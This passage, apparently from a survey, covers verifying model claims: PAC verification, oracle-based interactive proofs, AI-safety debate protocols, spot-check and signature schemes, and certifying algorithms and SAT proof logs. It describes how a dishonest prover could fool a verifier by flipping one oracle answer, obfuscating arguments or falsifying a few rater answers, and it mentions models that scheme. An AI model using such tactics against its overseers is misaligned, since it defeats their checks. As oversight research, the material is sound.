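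In the protocol by Goldwasser and colleagues, only the prover can get labels for chosen inputs. The verifier sends the prover a list of inputs to label, which includes some random examples whose labels the verifier already has. The prover can't tell which these are, so if it gives many false labels, it will probably get at least one of them wrong. A laboratory could use the same idea to check the results of controlled experiments when it has only observational data.

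*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) improves this protocol so that the number of examples no longer grows with n. It also gives protocols for juntas, functions that depend on only k of the n bits, and for AC⁰[2], the functions computed by polynomial-size circuits with a fixed number of layers of AND, OR, NOT and XOR gates.

| Class | Source | Verifier's examples | Conditions |
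|---|---|---|---|
| d thresholds side by side | Goldwasser and colleagues | about √d | error up to 2·Opt + ε |
| Fourier-sparse functions with t parities | Goldwasser and colleagues | polynomial in n, t and 1/ε | all inputs equally likely |
| Unions of d intervals | Mutreja and Shafer | √d/ε^2.5 | any distribution |
| Unions of d intervals | Bun and colleagues | √d/ε² | any distribution; prover's work not limited |
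| Unions of k disjoint rectangles, fixed dimension | Bun and colleagues | k^(6/7), times logarithms and a large power of 1/ε | any distribution; prover's work not limited |
| Juntas on k bits | Gur and colleagues | 2^k times a polynomial in k/ε | all inputs equally likely |
| AC⁰[2] circuits | Gur and colleagues | slightly more than polynomial in n | all inputs equally likely; error up to Opt times a power of log n |

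Shafer also lists protocols for quantum learning and for equilibria in games, but none for neural networks. Nobody appears to have published a protocol for neural networks that needs fewer examples than learning does.

The nearest result is probably a conditional one by Gur and colleagues for circuits of threshold gates, which resemble shallow networks of very simple neurons. The protocol would need an efficient algorithm that distinguishes functions close to such circuits from random functions, and common cryptographic assumptions imply that no such algorithm exists. Even with one, the guarantee would allow an error larger than the best possible by a factor that grows with the input's length.

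The result for rectangles also suggests that high-dimensional inputs will be difficult. In n dimensions, the bound on the power of 1/ε is on the order of n²·2^(2^(n+1)). That is about 1,000 for rectangles in a plane, and even a small image has hundreds of dimensions.

### Protocols for any class

Gur and colleagues also have a protocol that works for any finite class, including networks whose weights have a fixed number of digits. The verifier collects as many labelled examples as a learner would, on the order of d/ε², and sends them all to the prover. The prover returns a function that it claims makes nearly the fewest errors on them. The two parties then use GKR, the proof system for layered circuits, on a circuit that runs every function in the class on every example and compares their error counts. The circuit is enormous but shallow, because all the functions run side by side, so the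 verifier's computation stays manageable and is less than a learner's.

The honest prover in this protocol has to run that circuit. A network with 100 weights of 16 bits each has 2¹⁶⁰⁰ possible settings, or about 10⁴⁸¹. For 10 million weights, the number of settings has about 48 million digits. Gur and colleagues present the protocol as evidence that PAC verification becomes trivial if the honest prover has unlimited computing power.

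A second version of the protocol needs fewer labels. The verifier collects the same number of inputs but has labels for only a few, which it hides among the rest before asking the prover to label everything. With ε = 0.05 and a 5% chance of failure, about 590 hidden labels are enough. If the prover mislabels more than 0.6% of the inputs, it will almost certainly get at least one of the 590 wrong. The protocol needs far fewer labels than the √d bound because it assumes that each input has one fixed label, whereas the proof of the bound relies on labels that vary at random. The assumption fails if, for example, two radiologists can disagree about the same scan.

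The hidden labels could be useful even without the rest of the protocol. Gur and colleagues note that Goldwasser and colleagues had already described a version in which the verifier does the learning and the prover only supplies labels. A company could use this to check a labelling service and then train a neural network in the usual way. It would know that nearly all the labels were right, but not that its network was close to the best.

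Bun and colleagues use a different general method. The prover sends a complete description of the data distribution, along with the function that performs best on it. Without using any data, the verifier checks every function in the class to confirm that none does better on the described distribution. It then tests the description against its own examples, looking only for differences that functions in the class could detect. This works well for intervals on a line. For neural networks applied to photographs, the prover would need a nearly perfect statistical model of photographs, and the verifier would have to check every network. Bun and colleagues ignore the resources the prover needs so they can study the number of examples, though they suspect that efficient versions exist for their intervals and rectangles.

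*Verification of Statistical Properties* (2026) gives a general way to check that an unknown distribution is far from every member of a learnable class, but its verifier still needs about as many samples as a learner because it runs the learning algorithm on its own data.

### What the honest prover has to find

A more basic problem arises when the honest prover is limited to a realistic amount of computation. A successful protocol gives the verifier a function within ε of the best in the class, so running the honest prover and the verifier together on one machine is a learning algorithm with the same guarantee. If both run in polynomial time, so does the learning algorithm.

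Bun and colleagues note that, under standard complexity assumptions, no efficient algorithm can do this for halfspaces if the data distribution is arbitrary. A halfspace computes a weighted sum of its inputs and tests whether the sum exceeds a cut-off, much like a single artificial neuron. Learning a class of networks that contains the halfspaces can't be easier, because the best network is at least as good as the best halfspace. So under the same assumptions, no doubly-efficient protocol for such networks can work on every distribution. Letting the prover choose inputs and ask for their labels wouldn't help, since Vitaly Feldman showed that this ability adds essentially nothing in this setting.

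Protocols for particular distributions remain possible. Halfspaces become learnable if the inputs follow a normal distribution. An algorithm that Bun and colleagues cite takes roughly n^(1/ε²) time for inputs with n coordinates, so the exponent is about 400 when ε = 0.05.

Engineers train very good networks without any such guarantee. A seller might have the best network possible and be unable to prove it, because nobody knows how to rule out a better one. Completeness would then fail even though the seller is honest.

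For this reason, Mutreja and Shafer proposed comparing a model with the output of a specific algorithm instead of the best function in the class. The buyer would learn that the model is at most ε worse than what a stated training method would produce on average. Their protocol works for algorithms that use the data only through averages over the population. It saves data if, for each batch of averages, the examples fall into a small number of groups within which every example contributes the same values. Training a network by gradient descent uses such averages, one for each weight. But nearly every image would contribute a different set of values, so there would be almost as many groups as possible images, and the protocol would probably save no data. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) also builds protocols from population averages. It lets the parties state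 what counts as a good hypothesis, so again the hypothesis doesn't have to be the best in its class.

One protocol in this family covers neural networks because it treats training as a black box. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) verifies claims about how much each training example influenced a model's output. The verifier must perform on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² training runs itself, regardless of the number of training examples. Ignoring constants, that is about 300 runs for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, which is practical for a small classifier but not for a large language model.

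### What an ordinary test already provides

A buyer can measure a network's error rate without any proof from the seller. By Hoeffding's inequality, the error rate on n fresh examples differs from the true rate by more than t with probability at most 2·exp(−2nt²). With a 5% chance of failure, the buyer needs about 4,600 examples to get within 2 percentage points of the true rate, and about 18,400 to get within 1. These numbers don't depend on the size of the network, how the seller trained it or whether the seller is honest, but the seller has to fix the model before seeing the examples.

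For most buyers the network's error rate is the more useful number, since a network with 6% error may be far from the best of its class and still be adequate. A buyer who worries about overpaying can also compare the network with its rivals. Estimating the error rates of 100 rival models on the same examples, all to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence, takes only about 10,400 examples, because the number of examples grows with the logarithm of the number of models. These estimates don't rule out a better network, but the buyer can only choose among networks that have already been trained.

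If running the evaluation takes the most resources, a prover could do most of it. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes protocols in which the prover runs most of the evaluations and the verifier uses its own data to check the prover. They can confirm a claimed result even if it is far from the best the class could achieve.

Whether a model is the best in its class matters more for negative claims. A hospital that publishes anonymised records might want to know that no model of a given size can infer a patient's HIV status from them, and one model's failure to do so is weak evidence that none can. Bun and colleagues give the example of asking whether any small decision tree can pick out a group that is over-represented among patients with a disease. An ordinary test can't show that no such tree exists, but a certificate that every function in the class has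 high error could. Researchers have such certificates for thresholds and a few other simple classes, but not for neural networks.

PAC verification and ordinary tests both assume that future inputs will come from the same distribution as the verifier's examples. A classifier that passed on last year's patients may fail after the hospital buys a new scanner. Someone who can choose the inputs can concentrate on the ones the model gets wrong. The buyer can handle gradual change by testing again with 4,600 new labels each time. Under the lower bound, repeating a PAC verification of the 10-million-weight network would take at least about 4 million new labels.

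## Why natural-language and empirical claims lack a fixed sound verifier

A buyer tests a classifier by comparing its output with existing labels. Most questions people ask language models have no such labels, and no equation like the one for the greatest common divisor. A verifier for these questions would still have to be fixed in advance, require less computation than the task, be sound against every prover and rest on a formally defined F*. Questions about fairness, drug efficacy and the meaning of ordinary sentences fail different requirements.

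### Three obstacles

Two experienced lawyers can agree on every fact about a contract and still disagree about whether it is fair, so the question has no agreed F*. Completeness and soundness are defined relative to F*, so neither has a meaning here. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues restrict their protocol for human review to statements with a definite truth value. A lawyer could replace the question with a precise one, such as whether either party can end the contract at less than 30 days' notice, and a program might be able to check the answer. But somebody has to decide that the precise question captures fairness, and the verifier doesn't check that decision.

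Doctors can agree on what it would mean for a drug to work, for example that it reduces deaths within a year compared with a placebo, but the evidence has to come from patients. If the drug works, an honest prover can send the verifier a report of a successful trial, but a dishonest prover could send the same report if the drug did nothing. A verifier that sees only the question and the report has to treat the two cases alike, so it can't be both complete and sound unless its author already knew the answer. The verifier could run its own trial, but then checking would take as many resources as the task.

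Other claims have an answer that everyone would accept once they knew the circumstances. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a code review in which the programmer cites a library's documentation and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version of the library. A person can look up the version in a minute. A program written beforehand can do so only if its author foresaw that the version would matter, and the next dispute may depend on a time zone or on what the customer meant by "active user". Such claims fail the requirement that the verifier be fixed in advance. Adding context to the input helps only with the circumstances somebody thought to list.

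A program can still check parts of all these tasks. It can add up the payments in a contract, confirm that every cross-reference leads to an existing clause, and recompute a drug's reported effect from the table of trial results. It can confirm that a cited paper exists and contains the quoted words, though not that the paper supports the claim. It can run code on test inputs in a stated environment. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a conference schedule, which an organiser can check for clashes against fixed records of speakers and rooms. But these checks do not establish that a contract is fair or that a drug works.

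### Judgement and facts as an oracle

Researchers can reason about these tasks without formalising the judgement itself by treating the person, laboratory or database as an oracle, a function O that can be queried but not inspected. The task then becomes a program that sometimes calls O. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, give the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The program is a plan in plain English: search the literature, discard studies with clear methodological flaws, keep the randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and pool the results. It calls O to judge whether a study has a clear flaw. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) also treats a physician's view of an employee's medical records and a laboratory's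 toxicity test as oracle calls.

The task now has an F*, the program's output when O answers its questions, so the oracle's answers are correct by definition. If the people who judge the studies share a prejudice about caffeine research, a sound proof would establish only what the plan concludes with them as judges. For the drug, the oracle supplies the evidence that the input lacked. The remaining question is whether a verifier that consults the oracle a few times can check a program that consults it 10,000 times.

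Standard interactive proofs can't verify claims that depend on human judgment, such as a lawyer's judgment of a clause. Sumcheck ends with a check at a point such as (7, 5), which doesn't correspond to any actual clause, so the lawyer can't judge it. Kilian's argument system requires the prover to encode the whole computation, including the oracle's part, which here is the lawyer's judgment, and nobody has code for that. A better proof of the same theorems wouldn't help because, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, IP = PSPACE and the theorem about probabilistically checkable proofs are false relative to some oracles.

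### One wrong answer in 10,000

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, proved that no other method can work for every oracle either. They used a random oracle, which answers each new query with an independent coin toss and gives the same answer if the query is repeated. For any number t, there is a t-step computation with this oracle that no interactive proof or argument can check unless the verifier makes on the order of t queries.

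For example, suppose a program makes 10,000 yes-or-no queries to an oracle and accepts if the number of yeses is odd, so changing any one answer changes the outcome. A cheating prover picks one query at random, flips its answer, and otherwise behaves exactly as an honest prover would if the flipped answer were real. The verifier can detect this only by making the same query itself, because the other answers give no information about it. If the verifier makes 100 of the queries, it hits the altered one with probability 1%, so the cheating prover succeeds almost as often as an honest one. Cheating also takes hardly any more computation than honesty, so limiting the prover's computing power doesn't help.

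Human judgement has regularities that a protocol might exploit. For example, a lawyer who objects to one clause will probably object to a similar one. The theorem doesn't rule out protocols that rely on known structure in the oracle, but nobody has described the structure of human judgement precisely enough to use in a proof.

The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore holds, as Chen and colleagues report, that an interactive proof is relevant to AI safety only if it relativises, meaning that it still works when both parties can query an oracle. This is a rule of thumb rather than a theorem, and it applies only where checking depends on such judgement. The verifier for greatest common divisors needs no oracle, so its author can use any technique.

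### Two provers that compete

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way around this problem. Two provers defend opposite answers, and the verifier decides which has won. The researchers proved that debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, and their proof relativises.

A simple version repeatedly halves the computation, like Rothblum's starting protocol for long computations, but the opponent rather than the verifier picks which half to examine. An opponent that knows where the lie is will always pick the half that contains it. After 14 rounds, a computation of 10,000 steps has shrunk to a single step, which the verifier can check with one question to the oracle.

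The guarantee holds only if one prover is honest and can find any lie the other can invent. Irving, Christiano and Amodei assumed both provers had unlimited computing power. In the 2023 protocols by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the honest prover runs in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited power, and the verifier needs only a constant number of human judgements. But the prover has to write out an argument that a person could check in full, given enough time.

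If people's judgements vary, the prover states a probability, such as a 3/4 chance that a rater would call a study flawed. If the opponent objects, the verifier asks raters. The number of answers it needs is a constant, but it can be very large. If shifting the judgements by one percentage point can shift the final result by up to one point, the published protocol collects about 20 million answers to the disputed question, though a tighter analysis would presumably show that fewer are enough.

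A dishonest debater can also break an argument into parts that nobody can check, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take an example from Beth Barnes, in which the dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Both debaters can use a fast test to find out that the number isn't prime, so both know that one of these claims is false. But to show which one, the honest debater has to find a factor, and nobody knows how to do that quickly on an ordinary computer.

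In their alternative, prover–estimator debate, the opponent gives each part of the argument a probability of being true and doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover gains by showing that a probability is too high or too low. If one of ten claims is false and neither side can tell which, the opponent gives each claim 90%, and the prover can't point to a serious mistake. The work of estimating grows steeply with the number of parts. Ten parts multiply it by 2³⁰, or about a billion.

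An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts have little effect on the conclusion. Suppose the claim is that most studies find a drug effective. If two thirds of them do, nearly a sixth of all the studies could be flawed without changing the majority. Instability doesn't help a dishonest prover win, but this soundness guarantee is an average over questions, so the protocol could still fail on a particular one.

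*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a protocol whose guarantee holds for each question. The opponent can win by showing that an argument is too sensitive, as it would be if only 50 of 99 studies favoured the drug. Otherwise, the opponent picks one supporting claim to examine further. If the prover says that two thirds of the studies favour the drug but most do not, at least a quarter of the supposedly favourable studies must be misreported, so a random pick finds a misreported study with probability at least 1/4.

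If each claim rests on 99 others in this way, five levels deep, a single debate has at least a 1/4⁵ chance, or about one in a thousand, of finding a lie. About 4,700 debates are enough for a 99% chance, whereas examining every branch would take 9.5 billion judgements. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol that treats human judgement purely as a black box can do substantially better.

These theorems show that good strategies exist, but training still has to find them. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on this kind of oversight should centre on learning. The safety case in UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* depends on guarantees about how thoroughly training explores, good human input, and a solution to obfuscated arguments.

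### One prover and a fixed list of answers

Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two models of equal ability, one of them truthful, and that developers may not be able to arrange this. They keep a single prover and restrict the tasks instead. Their main protocols require the computation to be ε-robust, meaning that its output stays the same if at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. The most economical one works as follows:

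1. The prover runs the program and records every question to the oracle with its answer. It sends the verifier a short fingerprint of this list, computed with a hash function, and can't change the list afterwards.
2. The prover uses Kilian's argument system to prove that, given the answers on the list, the program asks exactly the questions on the list and accepts. This proof needs no oracle, because the list takes its place.
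3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random. The prover reveals them, and the verifier puts those questions to the oracle itself.
4. The verifier accepts if the proof is valid and every answer matches.

If at most a fraction ε of the listed answers are wrong, robustness ensures that the conclusion is still right. If more are wrong, the spot checks will probably find a wrong answer.

If a program needs 10,000 human judgements and ε = 0.02, its conclusion still holds with up to 200 wrong answers, and the verifier makes 100 checks. If more than 2% of the answers are wrong, the probability that all 100 checks miss them is at most 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.13. Chen and colleagues use a looser bound of about 1/3 for the error of the whole protocol, which allows for a failure of the cryptography. Five sequential runs bring this bound below 0.5% and use 500 judgements instead of 10,000. A program that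 needed a million judgements would still take 100 checks per run, because the number of checks depends only on ε.

The honest prover still needs all 10,000 answers. In the 2023 debate paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suppose that a trained model can predict people's answers. Here, the spot checks would test those predictions. The protocol also assumes that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. If raters contradict a correct entry 1% of the time, an honest prover has a 37% chance of passing 100 checks and a less than 1% chance of passing all five runs. Zhang and colleagues analyse the same trade-off for human reviewers, where each extra check also makes a true claim more likely to fail. The verifier could allow a few mismatches, but it would then need more checks to distinguish noisy ratings from dishonest entries.

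This protocol is an argument, meaning it is sound only against computationally bounded provers. Chen and colleagues also give a version that is sound against every prover, but that version needs more checks when later questions depend on earlier answers.

Their protocol for low-degree oracles works even if the computation isn't robust, but the oracle O must be a polynomial of low degree that the verifier can query at any point. The prover commits to a polynomial G that encodes the questions, so that G(i) is question number i, and to a polynomial F that encodes the answers. The verifier picks a random point u and uses one query to check that F(u) = O(G(u)). If even one answer is wrong, F and O(G) are different polynomials and agree at only a few points, like the two lines in sumcheck. With 10,000 questions and an oracle of degree 100, they agree at no more than about a million points, so a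 verifier that picks u from 2¹²⁸ values will almost never pick one of them.

Any database can be extended to such a polynomial, but someone trustworthy has to evaluate it at points that correspond to no record. A company that hosts a database might do this, but people can't, because asking for the value of G(u) is almost never a question that anyone could understand.

Chiesa and colleagues avoid both restrictions by having the oracle sign its answers. A digital signature lets anyone confirm who issued a statement and that nobody has altered it. The prover shows that every answer it used has a valid signature, so the verifier doesn't need to consult the oracle. This can also keep the underlying data secret, whereas a spot check on a drug candidate might reveal the molecule's structure.

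The verifier has to trust whoever signs. The physician also has to answer and sign all 10,000, so a model's predictions of those answers are no longer enough. Signatures therefore suit records that people produce anyway, such as laboratory results, better than judgements made specially.

| Protocol | Provers | Main assumptions | Judgements the verifier needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2023 | two | one honest prover; an argument that a person could check in full | a constant number |
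| Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2025 | two | one honest debater; a stable argument | one per debate |
| Li and colleagues | two | one honest debater; an argument that isn't too sensitive | one per debate |
| Chen and colleagues, robust computation | one | robustness; a secure hash function | 2/ε per run |
| Chen and colleagues, low-degree oracle | one | an oracle that is a low-degree polynomial; secure cryptography | one |
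| Chiesa and colleagues | one | a trusted signer; a secure hash function | none |

### Which tasks are robust

Chen and colleagues do not settle which realistic tasks are robust. A review of the evidence for a drug is robust if the evidence is lopsided, but not if 50 of 99 studies favour the drug. Li and colleagues show that robustness implies the kind of stability their own protocol needs, so nearly even evidence is a problem for both protocols.

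Lopsided majorities are also the easiest case to check without a prover, because the verifier can judge a random sample of the studies itself. A prover is more useful when later questions depend on earlier answers. Without the prover's list of questions, the verifier would have to do most of the work just to know which ones to sample. But this dependence can also destroy robustness. If a contract review begins by asking which country's law applies, a wrong answer can change every later question.

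The legal contract that Chen and colleagues use to motivate their work may not be robust either. If a contract is acceptable only when every passage is, one bad passage in 10,000 makes it unacceptable, and checking 100 random passages misses the bad one 99% of the time. The flaw can be as small as a misplaced comma, and the 2023 debate paper cites one that cost the US government $38.4 million.

Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This protects against careless raters, but not against a prover that chooses which answers to falsify. With five raters per passage, the prover can hide a bad passage by falsifying three of 50,000 answers, an even smaller share than one in 10,000.

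The judgements may also be poor. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that current proposals assume a single person can judge each part of a task clearly and correctly. Its example is how much an experiment on one model reveals about whether another is scheming (secretly pursuing aims of its own). Experts may disagree about this, and nobody knows how often such parts are easier to judge than the whole. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judgements varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. Robustness with ε = 0.02 allows for errors in 2% of the answers, but a blind spot that all the judges share could affect far more, and the spot checks would not reveal it.

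In the debates designed for stable arguments, an honest prover with a fragile argument may lose, so a true claim may be rejected. The robust-computation protocols instead assume that the program is robust, and if it isn't, a prover can lie about the one answer that matters and will probably get a false claim accepted. Someone therefore has to establish that the program is robust before relying on the protocol, and nobody seems to have done this for a realistic task that depends on human judgement.

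## Certificates in algorithms and working software

Programs that plan routes, allocate resources and test circuit designs answer precisely defined questions, so people can check the answers without relying on human judgment or experiments. Programmers have built certificates into many such programs since the 1990s. They were worried about bugs rather than deceit, but a sound checker rejects a wrong answer whatever caused it.

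### The bug in LEDA

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes how a bug got Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher interested in the idea. In 1991, they added a planarity test to LEDA, their popular library of algorithms. A graph is planar if it can be drawn on paper without any links crossing. In 1993, a researcher sent them a graph that the program had reported as non-planar, along with a drawing of it that had no crossings. They took some days to find the mistake. The published algorithm was correct, but they had implemented it incorrectly, and the program's bare "no" gave users no way to notice.

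Mehlhorn and Näher concluded that a program should prove its answers in a form the user can easily check. A certifying algorithm does this by returning a certificate with every answer. A separate program, the checker, takes the input, the answer and the certificate, and accepts only if the certificate proves the answer is right for that input. McConnell and colleagues also require the checker to be simple and its soundness to have a short proof. The user doesn't need to know how the algorithm found the certificate, or why one always exists. Such a checker is a verifier that sends the prover no questions, and its soundness error is usually zero, as it is for the greatest common divisor verifier.

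### Certificates for "yes" and for "no"

Suppose a wedding planner wants to seat the guests at two tables so that no enemies share a table. If this is possible, the seating plan is the certificate. If it isn't, the certificate is a ring with an odd number of guests, each an enemy of the next. The guests would have to alternate between tables around the ring, which is impossible with an odd number. In graph terms, the certificate is a two-colouring or an odd cycle. The usual algorithm colours one point, gives its neighbours the other colour, and continues outwards. If two linked points get the same colour, tracing back how each got its colour reveals an odd cycle.

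Planarity also has a certificate for each answer. For a planar graph, the program lists each point's neighbours in anticlockwise order. The checker uses these lists to trace and count the regions, including the outside. It then checks that points plus regions equal links plus 2, which is Euler's formula for connected graphs. A square with one diagonal has 4 points, 3 regions and 5 links, and 4 + 3 = 5 + 2. If the lists don't correspond to a drawing without crossings, the formula fails.

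For a non-planar graph, the program points to one of two forbidden patterns, which may have extra points along their links. One is five points that are all linked to each other, and the other is three points that are each linked to the same three others. Euler's formula shows why the first can't be drawn without crossings. With 5 points and 10 links, such a drawing would need 7 regions, but each region needs at least three links and each link borders at most two regions, so there can be at most 6. Kazimierz Kuratowski proved that every non-planar graph contains one of the two patterns, but a user who sees the pattern doesn't need his theorem to know that the graph is non-planar.

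These two problems are fairly easy to solve without help. It is much harder to find a maximum matching, the largest possible set of pairs in which nobody appears twice. Suppose ten students need to pair up for a project. Nine of them form three trios and will work with anyone in their own trio. The tenth, Hana, will work with one particular member of each trio. A program finds four pairs, and the teacher wonders whether five are possible.

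Jack Edmonds's certificate gives every student a number. Hana gets 1, everyone in the first trio gets 2, everyone in the second gets 3, and everyone in the third gets 4. The checker confirms that every permitted pair either includes someone numbered 1 or joins two people with the same number. Hana can be in only one pair, and each trio can form only one pair among its own members, so there can be at most 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 pairs. In general, if nᵢ people have the number i, the number of pairs is at most n₁ plus the sum of the other nᵢ, each halved and rounded down. Edmonds proved that there is always a numbering for which this bound equals the maximum number of pairs.

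LEDA's matching program has 280 lines of code and its checker has 26. The planarity program has 900 lines and its checkers have 130. Certification adds almost nothing to the running time for matching, but it slows the planarity test by a factor of 2 to 10. By 2010, McConnell and colleagues knew of more than 100 certifying algorithms, including ones for the problems that introductory algorithms courses usually cover.

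Even a short checker can have a mistake in its logic. For example, a checker for a list of shortest distances from a starting town might test that the starting town has distance 0, that no road offers a shorter route than the list gives, and that every other town's distance equals some town's distance plus the length of a road from there. These checks are sound if all roads have positive length, but they can accept a wrong list if some roads have zero length. Suppose town A is 1 km from the start, and zero-length roads run in both directions between A and B. A list that gives both towns distance 0 passes, because each town's distance equals the other's plus zero. Tests on real road maps would probably never expose the mistake.

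Other checks depend on a condition that the checker assumes. To show that a number isn't in a sorted list, a program can point to two neighbouring entries, one smaller than the number and one larger. This proves nothing if the list isn't sorted, and confirming that it is sorted requires reading the whole list.

### Proving that no plan does better

Linear programming finds the best plan when the objective and the constraints are all weighted sums. A factory might make x tonnes of one product at a profit of 3 per tonne and y tonnes of another at a profit of 2 per tonne. It can make at most 4 tonnes in total and at most 3 tonnes of the first product. The problem is to maximise 3x + 2y subject to x + y ≤ 4, x ≤ 3, and x, y ≥ 0.

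The plan (3, 1) satisfies the constraints and earns 3·3 + 2·1 = 11. To prove that no plan earns more, take the first constraint twice and add the second:

2(x + y) + x ≤ 2·4 + 3, which simplifies to 3x + 2y ≤ 11.

The certificate is the pair of multipliers (2, 1). The checker confirms that they aren't negative, that the combined left side is at least as large as the profit for every permitted x and y, and that the combined right side equals the claimed profit. A program that wrongly claimed a maximum of 10 could output the multipliers (1, 2), which give a right side of 10. But the left side would then be 3x + y, which counts only 1 for each tonne of the second product when the profit is 2, so the checker would reject the certificate.

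The duality theorem guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a linear program has a best plan. A problem with a million constraints may need sophisticated software to solve, but checking the answer takes only multiplication and addition. The check is useful in practice because popular solvers use rounded arithmetic, and McConnell and colleagues cite examples on which two of them, CPLEX and SoPlex, fail. An old version of Mathematica returned 2 when asked for the smallest x that equals both 1 and 2. Subtracting x = 1 from x = 2 gives 0 = 1, which certifies that no such x exists.

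Duality gives much weaker certificates when the variables have to be whole numbers. Suppose 100 jobs all clash, so only one can run, and for each pair, a constraint allows at most one to run. Doing half of every job satisfies all these constraints, so multipliers alone can't prove a limit below 50, although the true maximum is 1. Someone who notices that all the jobs clash can prove the limit of 1 in one line, but for most scheduling and routing problems nobody knows how to find a short argument for every case.

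| Question | Certificate for "yes" | Certificate for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Can two colours separate all linked points? | the colouring | an odd cycle |
| Is the graph planar? | neighbours in anticlockwise order | a forbidden pattern |
| Are there k separate pairs? | the pairs | Edmonds's numbering |
| Can a linear program reach the value v? | a plan | multipliers |
| Can a logical formula be true? | values for its variables | a proof log, possibly enormous |

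### Proof logs for "no solution exists"

The last row of the table is the satisfiability problem, or SAT. A SAT solver looks for true and false values that make a logical formula true. Engineers translate many other problems into SAT, such as whether two circuit designs always behave alike. If the solver finds values that work, they are a short certificate that the formula is satisfiable. If no such values exist, no known theorem guarantees a short certificate of that fact, like an odd cycle. If every unsatisfiable formula had one, NP and coNP would be the same class, which most complexity theorists doubt.

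SAT solvers therefore write a proof log, a list of the facts they derive on the way to a contradiction. Szeider (2026), in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*, gives an example with three variables, here called a, b and c:

| Line | Clause | Follows from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a or b or c | given |
| 2 | a or b or not c | given |
| 3 | a or not b | given |
| 4 | not a or b | given |
| 5 | not a or not b or c | given |
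| 6 | not a or not b or not c | given |
| 7 | a or b | 1, 2 |
| 8 | a | 7, 3 |
| 9 | not a or not b | 5, 6 |
| 10 | not a | 9, 4 |
| 11 | (empty) | 8, 10 |

To check line 7, the checker sets a and b to false. Line 1 then forces c to be true, which makes line 2 false, so a or b must be true. It checks the other new lines the same way. Line 11 has nothing left that could be true, so no values satisfy the formula.

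The standard format, DRAT, records the clauses that the solver adds and deletes. A newer format, LRAT, also records which earlier lines justify each addition, so the checker doesn't have to search for them. Both allow some steps that don't follow from earlier lines but can't turn a solvable formula into an unsolvable one. SAT Competition (2020) dropped an older format that spelled out every inference, because its logs took up too much space and no recent entrant wanted to produce them.

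Even compact logs can be huge. *Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2018) determines how far the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on can be coloured with five colours without a, b and a + b ever sharing a colour. With two colours the limit is 4. If 1 is red, then 2 must be blue (1 + 1 = 2), 4 must be red (2 + 2 = 4) and 3 must be blue (1 + 3 = 4). Now 5 can't be red, because 1 + 4 = 5, or blue, because 2 + 3 = 5. With five colours the limit is 160. A computer can find a valid colouring up to 160 in under a minute, and the result fits on one page. The proof that no valid colouring reaches 161 is 2.18 petabytes (over two million gigabytes), even after compression.

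Solving the problem took just over 14 years of processor time, spread over many machines. Producing the LRAT proof took another 20.5 years, and checking it took 15.6. The checker did about as much computation as the solver, so it isn't efficient in the way that the definition of a self-proving model requires. The certificate is still valuable because it lets the user trust a much simpler program instead of the solver and its elaborate search strategies.

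Checking sometimes takes fewer computing resources than solving. In *SATisfying the High School Identities but not Wilkie's Identity* (2026), one checker used less time and memory than the parallel solver whose proofs it checked, but another solver and checker in the same work didn't show this advantage.

### Checkers that are themselves proved correct

Heule's checker came with a formal proof of its own correctness, written in a proof assistant. Several such checkers now exist, and for one of them, cake_lpr, the proof covers the machine code that the processor runs. Usually an untrusted program first fills in details that the solver left out, and the verified checker then examines the completed proof. A bug in the untrusted program can make the checker reject a valid proof but can't make the checker accept an invalid one.

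Competition rules have made these tools standard. Under SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, solvers in the 2026 Main track got 5,000 seconds and 32 gigabytes of memory per problem and had to supply certificates for both satisfiable and unsatisfiable answers. A solver that produces a wrong answer or certificate is disqualified under SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*. In 2025, the checking tools had 45,000 seconds, nine times as long as the solver, and a problem counted as unsolved if they ran out of time. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that checking takes roughly as long as solving, and much less time with LRAT.

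Some fast methods cannot yet produce certificates. The 2026 competition had an Experimental track for such techniques, and its Parallel track required certificates only for formulas with a solution. The research group SAtRes won the Parallel track and entered another version that checked its proofs as it ran. SAtRes reports in *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) that this version performed significantly worse overall, but it also used a different underlying solver, so checking may not explain the whole difference.

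Huge proofs are also hard to store. *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (2026) checks each proof, then deletes it and publishes only a short fingerprint, so a sceptical reader would have to solve the problem again to get a proof to check. Szeider's tool makes this easier by checking a proof while the solver is still writing it. It processed 174 terabytes of proofs for a geometry problem without storing them, and turned the result into a theorem in the proof assistant Lean. But on one 276-megabyte proof, it needed about 15 times as much processor time as the fastest verified checker in the comparison.

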